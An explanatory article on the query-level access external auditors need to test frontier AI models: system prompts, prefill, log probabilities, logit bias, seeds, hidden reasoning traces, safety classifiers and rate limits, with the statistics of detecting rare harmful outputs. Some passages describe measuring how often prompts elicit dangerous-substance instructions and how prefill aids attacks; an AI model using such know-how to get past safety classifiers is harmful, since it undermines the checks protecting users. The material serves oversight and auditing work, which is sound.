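# What query-level access external auditors of frontier AI models need

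## What can an auditor see and control when querying a model?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Their developers mostly keep them on their own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send text to a model and receive text back. Outsiders who want to know what such a model can do, or whether its developer describes it truthfully, mostly use the same API or the public chat product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. How much an outsider can establish therefore depends on which settings the interface accepts and what it returns besides the reply.

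An external auditor is any person or body outside the developer that tests a model or checks the developer's claims about it. External auditors include specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, university researchers and journalists. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call an auditor "external" if the audited organisation hires it and "third-party" if not. The distinction matters for independence, but both kinds of auditor can send the same queries.

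Audits have different aims. An auditor may test what the model can do at its best (capability), such as whether it can find and exploit a software flaw, or what it tends to do when nobody steers it (disposition), such as flattering or deceiving a user. Other audits look for bias against groups of people, or for training data that the model has memorised and can reproduce. Others check whether the model on sale matches the developer's statements or meets a legal requirement.

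### What goes in

Suppose an auditor suspects that a model is biased in hiring. She writes a program that sends the model a CV, asks whether to interview the applicant, and tells it to answer Yes, No or Maybe. Then she sends the same CV under a different name.

The model receives more text than the auditor's question. The text begins with the system prompt, which contains instructions that the developer or the operator of a product places before the conversation. Users of a chat product often never see it. Through an API, the auditor can usually write her own system prompt, for example one saying that the model assists a recruiter. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one such API, calls this text the "developer message" for newer models and says the model should follow it regardless of what the user sends.

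The conversation so far follows the system prompt. In the OpenAI interface, the querier supplies this history as a list, including the messages attributed to the model. An auditor can therefore edit it and insert answers that the model never gave. Some interfaces have also accepted a prefill, which is text the querier writes as the start of the model's reply for the model to continue. With the prefill "My recommendation is", the next token would very likely be the verdict. Providers have begun to withdraw several features, including prefill. Anthropic's September 2026 guide, *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, lists it among the inputs that return an error.

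In each query, the auditor also names the model that should answer. A snapshot is a named version of a model that should not change while the provider offers it. OpenAI lists both dated names, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, and bare names, such as gpt-5.5, but it lists only bare names for the GPT-6 models. An auditor cannot tell from a bare name alone whether the model behind it has changed.

### From logits to a token

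Software cuts all this text into tokens, the words and word fragments in which a model reads and writes ("unfairness" might become "un", "fair" and "ness"). The model processes the whole sequence and computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which often has a hundred thousand entries or more. A higher logit means a likelier next token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

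pᵢ = exp((zᵢ + bᵢ) / T) / Σⱼ exp((zⱼ + bⱼ) / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. The logit bias bᵢ is a number the querier may add to a chosen token's logit, and is otherwise zero. The log probability, or logprob, of token i is the natural logarithm of pᵢ.

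This example uses the tokens Yes, No and Maybe, with logits 2, 1 and 0, and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. At a temperature of 1 and with no logit bias, the exponentials of the logits are 7.389, 2.718 and 1. They add up to 11.107, so the probability of Yes is 7.389 / 11.107 = 0.665. The same method gives the other rows.

| Setting | Yes | No | Maybe |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, no bias: probability | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
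| T = 1, no bias: log probability | −0.408 | −1.408 | −2.408 |
| T = 0.5, no bias: probability | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| T = 2, no bias: probability | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |
| T = 1, bias of +2 on No: probability | 0.259 | 0.705 | 0.035 |

The log probabilities in the second row differ by exactly 1, as the logits do. When no bias is applied, the difference between two log probabilities equals the difference between their logits divided by T, so an auditor who sees log probabilities knows the logits up to a constant.

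Adding the same logit bias to Yes and No doesn't change the odds between them, because it multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. OpenAI's interface accepts values from −100 to 100, and the extremes should in practice ban a token or force its selection. An auditor could therefore add 100 to both Yes and No to rule out Maybe and every other evasion without favoring either answer.

To pick a token, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1. In the first row of the table, a number below 0.665 yields Yes, one from 0.665 up to 0.910 yields No, and anything higher yields Maybe. A seed fixes the series of random draws, so a run can in principle be repeated. OpenAI promises only a best effort to make seeded runs repeatable, and it now marks the seed setting as deprecated, which warns customers not to rely on it.

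These settings determine what an auditor can observe. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the token with the highest logit. If changing the name on the CV lowered the probability of Yes from 0.665 to 0.55, she would read "Yes" in both cases and miss the difference. Many interfaces also offer top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens, in order, until their combined probability reaches a threshold, and drops the rest. With a threshold of 0.9, the software would keep Yes and No, rescale their probabilities to 0.731 and 0.269, and drop Maybe, so she would never see it however often she asked. This is a serious handicap when auditing rare behaviour, and it is worse if the provider fixes the threshold without disclosing it.

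The software appends the chosen token to the text, the model computes a new set of logits, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an end marker or the reply reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the text before it:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The log probability of a reply is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. OpenAI's reference page includes a sample reply to the message "Hello!" with its log probabilities. (The sample is labelled GPT-6 Sol but timestamped December 2023, so the numbers probably come from an older model.) The first token, "Hello", has a log probability of −0.317, which is a probability of 0.73, and the next most likely token, "Hi", has −1.319, or 0.27. The log probabilities of the nine tokens in "Hello! How can I assist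 you today?" add up to −0.407, so at a temperature of 1 the model would produce exactly these words about two times in three. An auditor can learn this from a single query, but without log probabilities would have to send the message many times and count.

OpenAI's API shows an auditor only part of a model's output probabilities. It returns log probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position and uses −9999 as a placeholder for any token outside that group.

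### Hidden reasoning, filters and limits

Since 2024, many models have generated a long stretch of working text, called a reasoning trace, before the visible reply. The trace's tokens come out of the same loop as the reply, but the provider decides whether the querier can read them. Most providers return them, according to OpenRouter, a service that passes queries on to many companies' models. OpenAI does not. Its guide *Reasoning models* explains that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and learn how many there were, from a few hundred to tens of thousands, but cannot see them. In the guide's sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so the customer can read only about a seventh of the output. On request, OpenAI supplies a summary, or an encrypted copy that the customer can send back with the next query but cannot read.

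Hidden reasoning also changes what a log probability means. The chance of a reply y now depends on every trace r that the model might have produced on the way:

P(y | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) · P(y | x, r)

Log probabilities attached to the visible reply give only the probability of that reply given the one reasoning trace the model happened to produce. If half of all traces ended in a firm Yes and the other half in a firm No, each reply would show a probability close to 1 even though the model was evenly split. The auditor would still have to repeat the query to detect the split. Log probabilities may also be unavailable. In July 2025 Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, listed log probabilities, logit bias and temperature among the settings that the reasoning models did not support.

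Many providers run safety classifiers, separate models that screen the prompt, the reply or both, and can block either before the reply arrives. Filter status indicates whether such a block occurred. OpenAI's interface gives the reason a reply ended, and one possible value indicates that its content filters omitted content. If the model itself declines, the refusal message appears in a separate field. Anthropic marks a classifier's block as a refusal and adds the category of the restriction.

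Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* warns that a blocked query returns a successful response, so a test program that counts only errors will miss it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same capabilities, but only Fable 5 has the classifiers that block queries. An auditor who scored blocks as failed tasks would give the same underlying model two different capability scores. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page for Amazon cloud customers, says classifiers block some requests in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and that refusal rates are "materially higher" than on earlier Claude models.

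A rate limit caps how many queries a customer may send in a given time. This matters to auditors because most audit findings are frequencies, which take repeated queries to estimate. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that rate limits on commercial products may keep evaluators from reaching statistically significant results.

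### Black, grey and white boxes

People who write about audits usually describe access by colour, using terms from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gives the standard definitions. With black-box access, an auditor can design inputs, send them and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's inner workings, such as sampling probabilities or some activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing its output). White-box access covers the whole system: the weights (the model's learned numbers), the activations, the gradients (which show how small changes would alter the result) and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). The paper adds a separate category, outside-the-box access, for documentation, code, training data and the developer's own test results.

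Query-level access covers everything an auditor can send to, set on and receive from a model through its interface. An auditor who receives only replies has black-box access, while one who also receives log probabilities has the most limited form of grey-box access. Query-level access does not include activations or weights. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) assigns level 0 to the output alone, level 1 to logits or log probabilities, level 2 to the last hidden layer, and successively higher levels to earlier layers, back to the first. Query-level access covers levels 0 and 1.

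"Black-box" and "grey-box" each cover several kinds of access. Charnock and colleagues count the raw reasoning trace and the ability to turn off safety classifiers as black-box access, but log probabilities and control over the sampling algorithm as grey-box. Under this scheme, a paying customer who can see a few log probabilities has grey-box access, while an evaluator who can read the full reasoning trace with the safety classifiers off may have only black-box access. For many audits, the evaluator's access is surely more useful.

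*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after an incident, uses "grey-box" differently, to mean access to server logs, system prompts and records of the model's tool use, but not the weights. The typical holder of this access is a business that runs another company's model. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes an auditing method that compares a model's next-token probabilities before and after fine-tuning. It classes the method as grey-box because it needs more than generated text but no access to the model's internals. The method uses the ranking of tokens, so it works with either log probabilities or logits, but it can work poorly if the interface returns only the top five tokens and the two models' lists barely overlap. The feasibility of such an audit therefore depends on how many tokens the interface returns, a limit found in the provider's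 documentation but not implied by the term "grey-box". An audit report is more informative if it lists the specific access features its authors had than if it gives only the label.

### The first study of what researchers need

The first systematic study of which access outside researchers need came from Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. They sorted access into five categories:

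- sampling, which covers automated prompting, logits and probabilities, and the choice of sampling algorithm
- fine-tuning
- inspecting the model's internals
- modifying those internals while the model runs
- "meta" access, meaning training data, versions from earlier in training, sibling models of other sizes, and plain information about the model

Query-level access corresponds closely to the sampling category, plus one item that they file under "meta": knowing which model is answering.

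Bucknall and Trager classified 66 AI safety papers by the type of model access the researchers used. Thirty came from the publication lists of five AI laboratories, and the other 36 cited those papers. In 32 papers the researchers had internal access to the models they studied, in 22 they used openly available models, in six they used only an API, and in six they combined these types of access. Five of the six API-only papers were about measuring a model's capabilities or safety. None of the 25 papers on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, used only an API.

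Of 12 researchers interviewed, seven, all at universities, said access was a main factor in which projects they took on. Eight complained that APIs came with too little information about the model. As an example of the harm this caused, the report describes an author who published explanations for a model's odd behaviour on the assumption that its developer had trained it with human feedback, and later learned from several sources that it had not.

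Basic sampling, preferably with some fine-tuning, was enough for many evaluations because they mostly measured behaviour. However, several interviewees pointed to the cost of running enough queries. The researchers also thought it important to move beyond purely behavioural tests, and one expected deeper access to matter more as systems grew more capable.

This is weak evidence that auditors today can manage with replies alone. A count of published papers reflects the access researchers had, since those who lacked the access a project needed mostly did not write the paper. The interviews partly correct for this, but there were only 12. More importantly, "basic sampling" revealed more in 2023 than it does now. A reply from a model of that year contained all the text the model generated, whereas a reply from a current reasoning model may be a small part of it, with the rest in a long hidden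 trace.

Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a "research API" for trusted outsiders. It would provide logits, a choice of sampling algorithms, fine-tuning, fuller information about the model, families of related models, and continued access to older versions after new ones are released. They left out weights and activations, which they considered too sensitive to share while the methods that use them were still immature. The commercial interfaces of August 2023 offered much less than they recommended. OpenAI returned log probabilities for the five most likely tokens, while Anthropic and Google returned none. Only OpenAI offered fine-tuning as a standard feature, and only for its older GPT-3 models.

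## How many queries does an audit need, and does controlling randomness help?

An auditor who receives only text has to count. In the hiring example, she sends the same CV n times and records the share of replies that say Yes. If each reply is an independent draw with probability p of a Yes, the standard error of that share, meaning its typical distance from p, is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.665 and 1,000 replies, the standard error is 0.015, so she knows p to within about 3 percentage points at 95% confidence. Halving the error takes four times as many replies. The new name lowered p to 0.55, and she would need about 280 replies per name for an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level. Text alone is enough to detect a difference of this size if she samples at a temperature above zero.

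### Rare behaviour

Many of the behaviours that concern auditors are much rarer. The chance that n replies contain no instance of a behaviour with rate p is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The same result gives the "rule of three", which states that if a behaviour never occurs in n replies, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. A model that misbehaves in 300 of every million replies could therefore show no misbehaviour in an audit of 10,000 replies.

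| True rate | Queries for a 50% chance of at least one sighting | Queries for a 95% chance | Queries to measure the rate with a standard error of 10% of its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 70 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 700 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 70,000 | 300,000 | 10,000,000 |

The numbers in the last column are much larger because the precision of a measured rate depends on the number of sightings, and a standard error of 10% requires about 100 sightings.

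The 300,000 queries in the bottom row, which give an auditor a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, would cost $13,200 on Claude Fable 5.2 if each query had 500 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so the input would cost $1,200 and the output $12,000. Anthropic charges half as much for batch jobs, which return their results later, so the total would fall to $6,600. Measuring the rate to within 10% would cost $440,000 at the standard price.

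Most of the output may be reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, customers cannot switch reasoning off on these models, and they pay for it as output. If the model generated 10,000 tokens per query instead of 1,000, the 300,000 queries would cost $121,200. Other companies charge similar prices. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so the same number of queries would cost $16,500 at 1,000 output tokens each.

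Rate limits are a smaller obstacle than money. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists the lowest limits for Fable 5.2 as 4,000 requests, 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute. The run with short replies would reach the output limit first and take 50 hours. At the highest standard limits, it would take a little over six. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, customers on one tier can use a million tokens a minute, enough to finish the run in under eight hours.

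However, Anthropic also caps each customer's monthly spending, at $500 on its Start tier, $1,000 on the next and $200,000 on the third. At $500 a month the run would take 27 months, or 14 with the batch discount, and the model would be long out of date by then. Customers can ask for a higher tier, and Anthropic moves them up automatically as they build a usage history. A university group with a new account would still do well to settle its spending limit before it designs the audit.

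### Choosing the prompts

All these figures assume that the prompts come from a fixed distribution, and p is an average over that distribution. Suppose a model rejects every applicant who mentions a trade union, and one CV in 100,000 does. An auditor who picks CVs at random needs 300,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing such a rejection. If she already suspects the pattern, she needs only a handful that mention a union. If none of her CVs mentions one, she won't find the pattern however many queries she sends. The upper bound of 3/n likewise covers only prompts drawn the way hers were.

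She also has to divide her queries between new prompts and repeats of old ones. With m prompts and k replies to each, the standard error of the overall rate follows from

SE² = B/m + W/(mk)

where B is the variance of the rate from one prompt to another and W is the average variance among replies to the same prompt. Suppose a behaviour always occurs on a fifth of prompts and never on the rest. W is then zero and B is 0.16. If she spends 1,000 queries on 10 prompts, the standard error is 0.13, which is nearly useless for a rate of 0.2. If she spends them on 1,000 different prompts, it is 0.013.

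Choosing prompts is the harder problem because the formula assumes the prompt distribution is already chosen. Nobody has a complete list of the situations a model will be used in, and the provider has the best record of how people use it. A larger query budget helps only if the auditor has good ideas about which prompts to try. Controlling randomness doesn't help her choose them. A seed only fixes which replies she draws. A temperature of 0 brings W close to zero, but it also pushes the rate on each prompt towards 0 or 1, which changes B and can increase it.

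### What seed and temperature control offer

A working seed lets an auditor reproduce a result. If one reply in 300,000 contains advice on hiding evidence from investigators, she can send the developer the prompt, settings and seed, and its engineers can reproduce the reply with a single query. Without the seed, they would need about as many queries as she did and might conclude that she had made a mistake.

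Controlling the temperature helps an auditor distinguish differences between models from differences in how they were run. In the hiring example, the probability of Yes was 0.867 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.665 at a temperature of 1. If a developer publishes a result measured at 0.5 and the public interface samples at 1, the auditor will get a different figure, and more queries will measure the gap more precisely but not close it. Charnock and colleagues argue that access to sampling controls would help third parties validate developers' reported results. If the developer disclosed the temperature, the auditor could explain the gap, but she would have to set the temperature herself to check the developer's figure.

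Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the variation between replies to the same prompt. But the auditor then sees only the reply made by choosing the most likely token at each step, and misses the less likely replies that an audit of rare behaviour is meant to examine. For some current models, the provider no longer accepts a temperature setting.

Finding a rare behaviour in a single model still takes the same 300,000 queries under either setting, although auditors can sometimes use log probabilities to detect a rare output without waiting for it to appear.

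### Comparing models on shared draws

Seeds can save queries when the auditor compares two things. Let A and B be the scores of two models on a prompt, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The variance of the difference between them is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The two models' scores on a given prompt are independent, with zero covariance, if the models use separate random draws. Models that share the same draws tend to succeed and fail together, which makes the covariance positive and reduces the variance of the difference between their scores. Fewer samples then give the same precision.

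The same arithmetic applies to one model and two versions of a CV. Suppose again that the model answers Yes when a random number falls below its probability of Yes, which is 0.665 for one version and 0.55 for the other. With separate draws, the variance of the difference between the two answers is 0.223 + 0.248 = 0.470. With a shared draw, the answers differ only when the number falls between 0.55 and 0.665, which happens 11.5% of the time, so the variance falls to 0.115 × 0.885 = 0.102. The auditor would then need about 60 replies per name instead of 280.

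She could even do without statistics. If the name made no difference to the probabilities, identical draws would always give identical replies, so a single disagreement would prove that it did. Twenty-five pairs would give her a 95% chance of finding one. (This wouldn't yet prove discrimination, because almost any edit to a prompt shifts the probabilities slightly. She would have to show that the shift goes the same way across many CVs.)

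*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) develops the theory of such comparisons and tests it. The paper uses Gumbel-Max sampling, which draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary, adds it to that token's log probability and picks the token with the highest total. Each token is therefore picked with the probability the model assigns it. If two models share the same random numbers, a token picked under the first is also picked under the second whenever the second raises its probability relative to every other token. The paper proves that sharing random numbers reduces the variance of the comparison when both models choose between the same two one-token answers. When there are more than two one-token answers, the proof holds only for models that are similar enough.

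The experiments used small open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. In one, Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions in college computer science, ten times each with different seeds. Estimating the difference in their accuracy to within about 3.4 percentage points took 40% fewer samples with shared random draws than with separate ones. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models, such as an original and a compressed copy. It disappeared for very different models, because their scores were essentially uncorrelated even with shared draws.

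This makes the method well suited to auditing changes to a model, such as an update or a new safety measure, but poorly suited to ranking rival companies' products. It also requires both models to use the same token vocabulary, which rival companies' models usually don't. The savings are probably smaller for current frontier models than in these experiments, because two models have many chances to diverge during a long reasoning trace, and once they do, the shared random draws apply to different texts.

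Models can be ranked by pairwise comparison, in which a judge picks the better of two replies. Corvelo Benz and colleagues showed that separate and shared draws can then produce different rankings of three or more models, even with unlimited samples. In their worked example, three models give the preferred answer to one question with probabilities of 0.40, 0.48 and 0.50, and to another with probabilities of 1.00, 0.90 and 0.89. The first model has the highest average probability, but its win rate is the lowest of the three with separate draws and the highest with shared draws.

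The discrepancy arises because either model can win by chance when the draws are separate. On the first question, the third model beats the first 30% of the time and loses 20% of the time with separate draws. With shared draws, it wins 10% of the time and never loses. Wins minus losses is 10 points in both cases, so an auditor who cannot share draws can rank the models by that difference and get the same order as with shared draws.

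### Why the same seed can give different replies

All of this assumes that the same seed and settings give the same reply. On commercial services they often don't, even at a temperature of 0, where the software makes no random draws.

The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, a computer evaluates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1, but (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because rounding 0.1 + 10²⁰ drops the 0.1. A model computes its logits from an enormous number of such sums, and a different order shifts the logits slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, the shift can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply then continues from different text.

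Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, attributes the change in order between identical queries to batching. A server handles many customers' queries together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up the sums. Engineers often blame the chip's parallel cores, which may finish in an unpredictable order, but the paper rejects this explanation. The calculations that produce a reply don't depend on which core finishes first, and a server that receives exactly the same set of requests returns exactly the same results. The reply an auditor gets does depend on how busy the server was when she sent the query, which she can neither see nor control.

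To measure the effect, the company asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0. The model gave 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

The remedy is to make the calculations "batch-invariant", so that the software adds numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. This requires rewriting the code for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones). With the new versions, all 1,000 replies were identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic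 version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for running models, adopted the approach.

Besides installing this software, a provider that wanted to guarantee repeatable replies would have to accept a seed with each query, keep the sampling procedure fixed, and keep the same weights and software version available. It would also have to send repeat queries to the same type of chip, because batch-invariant software can still give different results on different hardware. Models that route each token to a few specialised sub-networks need extra care, because other customers' tokens in the batch can affect the routing.

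None of this seems prohibitive for a service that only auditors use, because a slowdown of about 60% matters much less on a small share of traffic than on all of it. But OpenAI's move to deprecate its seed setting suggests that providers currently see little reason to make the effort.

### Checking that the promised model produced a reply

Shared seeds can also help auditors detect when a provider serves a cheaper version of the model it promised, or when a bug corrupts the sampling. Token-DiFR, a method introduced in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), checks replies against a trusted copy of the model. The paper cites a fault in Anthropic's service that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went undetected for weeks.

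The verifier needs the model's weights, the prompt, the reply, the settings and the seed. She doesn't generate a new reply, because one early mismatch would send it down a different path. Instead she feeds the provider's reply into the trusted copy and computes the logits at every position. She then uses the seed to recreate the random numbers, multiplies them by the temperature, adds them to the logits, and sees which token should have won. The score for a position is the winning total minus the total of the token the provider reported:

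δ = (ℓ_w + T·g_w) − (ℓ_r + T·g_r)

Here ℓ is a token's logit and g is its random number. The token that should have been sampled is marked w, and the one the provider reported is marked r. If w and r are the same token, δ is zero.

Suppose the logits for Yes, No and Maybe are 2, 1 and 0, the temperature is 1, and the seed gives the random numbers 0.3, 1.2 and 0.4. The totals are 2.3, 2.2 and 0.4, so the output should be Yes. If the provider reported No, the score is 0.1, which rounding might explain, but if it reported Maybe, the score is 1.9, which rounding almost certainly doesn't explain. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with the averages from honest runs on several types of chip.

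Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method could distinguish a model with its weights compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as compressing only the model's working memory, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When results from different chips were pooled for the largest model, the basic score couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

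A verifier without the seed can still measure how probable the reply is under the trusted copy, but this test takes roughly 5 to 10 times as many samples for some faults, including compressed weights. It is also easy to evade. When the researchers adjusted a compressed model's temperature so that its replies had the right average probability, the test did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still worked. More samples would not fix the simpler test, because the adjustment removed the difference it measures.

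At temperature 0, the verifier needs no seed because the model should always choose the most likely token. Checking outputs at this setting is enough to catch honest mistakes, but a dishonest provider could run the proper model only for temperature-0 queries and a cheaper one for all others.

The need for the weights is a much bigger obstacle for outside auditors, because only a closed model's developer, or someone it gives the weights to, can run the check. An outsider therefore can't tell from a seed alone which model answered. The seed does make her records more useful, because a regulator or another trusted body with the weights could later check her stored prompts, seeds and replies.

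### Can more queries replace a seed?

When auditors are measuring rates or comparing models, more queries can make up for not controlling the seed. If shared random draws would reduce the number of samples needed by 40%, an auditor without a seed needs about 1.7 times as many samples, and if the reduction would be 75%, four times as many. A provider can cover the difference with free queries or a higher spending cap, either of which is far easier than rebuilding its software for exact repeatability. The auditor can also get part of the reduction without a seed by giving both models the same prompts. Questions that are hard for one model will often be hard for the other, and that covariance makes the comparison more precise.

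More queries are a poor substitute for a seed when someone has to reproduce one particular reply. A behaviour that occurs in half of all replies needs no seed, because anyone can see it within a few attempts. Seeing a one-in-100,000 reply again would cost another $13,200 at Fable 5.2's prices, with a 5% chance of finding nothing. A provider's signed record that its model produced the reply would settle a dispute just as well as a working seed, and it doesn't require deterministic software. The seed is essential only for checking a provider that may be cheating, and that check also requires the weights. An auditor limited to queries should therefore ask for more queries before asking for seeds.

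## What do log probabilities and logit bias add?

An auditor with log probabilities can measure how likely an output is without waiting for the model to produce it. Suppose a model gives each token in a ten-token sentence a probability of 0.3, given the tokens before it. The probability of the whole sentence is then 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If the provider's software can score a sentence she supplies, she can get this figure from one query. With only text output, she would need about 500,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing the sentence at least once, and 17 million to measure its rate to within 10%.

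Whether she gets this saving depends on the interface, because "log probabilities" can mean three different things.

### Sampled tokens, alternatives and supplied text

The most basic version gives the log probability of each token the model sampled. From these, the auditor learns how likely the reply she received was, but nothing about any other reply, so she can't learn the probability of her ten-token sentence unless the model writes it.

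A richer version adds a top-k list, which gives the k most likely tokens at each position. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a guide for Google's cloud customers, uses the example of a model that classifies a lukewarm remark about a restaurant as Positive, Negative or Neutral. The model answers Neutral, with a log probability of −0.0214 (97.9%), and the list adds Positive at −4.8219 (0.8%) and Negative at −5.6293 (0.4%). An auditor who counted replies would need about 830 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one Negative. Google's interface lists up to 20 alternatives, as OpenAI's does. But each list depends on the tokens the model has already written, so the alternatives at the fifth position, for example, may have nothing to do with the sentence the auditor cares about.

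The ten-token example needs a different feature, one that scores text the auditor supplies. The auditor sends a passage, and the software runs it through the model once, without sampling, and returns the log probability of each token given the ones before it. Researchers call this teacher forcing, and anyone who has a model's weights can do it. Google's and OpenAI's chat interfaces return log probabilities only for tokens that the model generates.

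An auditor can sometimes compute a passage's score from top-k lists. If the interface accepts prefill, she enters the first token, looks up the second in the list, adds it to the prefill and repeats, using one query per token. A list of 20 always includes any token with a probability above 1/21, or about 4.8%, because at most 20 tokens can be that likely. She can therefore score a passage of ten tokens that each have a probability of 0.3. However, a single unlikely token may be missing from the list, which leaves her with only an upper bound for the whole passage.

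### Rare outputs

Work on estimating probabilities too small to measure by sampling started with tiny models. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used three models, with one, two and four layers. They ran the models at a temperature of 0, so only the input was random, and estimated how often a random input of a given type, such as Python code, would make a particular token the model's top choice. To find the true probabilities, they ran 4.3 billion random inputs of each type. They then picked tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

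The best methods searched for inputs that triggered the token, then corrected for having searched. They beat random sampling but needed gradients. A simple baseline, which needed only logits, measured how far the target token's logit fell below the highest one on many inputs, fitted a bell curve to those gaps, and estimated how often the gap would reach zero. An auditor could compute the same gaps from log probabilities, but a list of the top 20 tokens will usually omit a target this rare. Parulekar and Liu (2026) later found, in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, that the input searches often found no trigger for the rarest tokens and so returned an estimate of zero. Their own method uses activations, which query-level access does not include.

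Log probabilities were more useful in a study of full-size commercial models. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a small test whether a model would misbehave after many more queries. Most of the danger comes from the few prompts most likely to elicit the behaviour, so they measured that likelihood, p, for every test prompt, including those that had produced only refusals. They found that the score −log(−log p) for the worst prompts rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts.

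If one test prompt in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴, the size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, for a tenfold increase in prompts. If it keeps falling at that rate, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. The researchers fitted their line to the ten highest scores in each test. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

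In most of these experiments, the "behaviour" was one fixed sentence containing instructions for making a dangerous substance, and the researchers could compute its probability in a single run of the model. This measure is crude because it excludes replies that give the same instructions in a different order. They also tried scoring only the key word in the sentence, which gives higher probabilities but matches a real attack only if the attacker can use prefill. They checked the method by sampling from Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 10,000 prompts and at least 100 replies to each, and counted any reply that contained the key word. Their forecasts of the worst prompt's probability were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. The method therefore works on text alone, but requires a million replies or more.

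Log probabilities apply to exact strings of tokens, but auditors usually care about behaviours that a model could express in countless ways. Importance sampling can estimate how often such a behaviour occurs by drawing replies from a second model that produces it more often, then correcting for the difference in probability. Suppose a harmful reply has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the model being audited and 1 in 10 under the second model. Each harmful reply then gets a weight of 0.001. If 50 of 500 replies are harmful, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. The same number of replies from the audited model would probably have included no harmful ones.

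*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) builds the second model by altering the first one's activations. In its tests, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests harmfully when it always took the likeliest token, but gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them across 10,000 sampled replies per request. Importance sampling matched such brute-force estimates with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the model's weights to produce the second model. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, this method was on average over 800 times more efficient than plain sampling in the settings that could be checked best, though the paper tests it only on models with 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

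Both methods need the weights, but only to build the second model. The correction needs only the audited model's score for supplied text, so an outsider could in principle write the replies with an open model and have the provider score them. But the correction for a reply is a product over its tokens, so a handful of replies will dominate the estimate unless the two models are very similar. Angell and colleagues leave a version that needs only prefill and output logits to future work.

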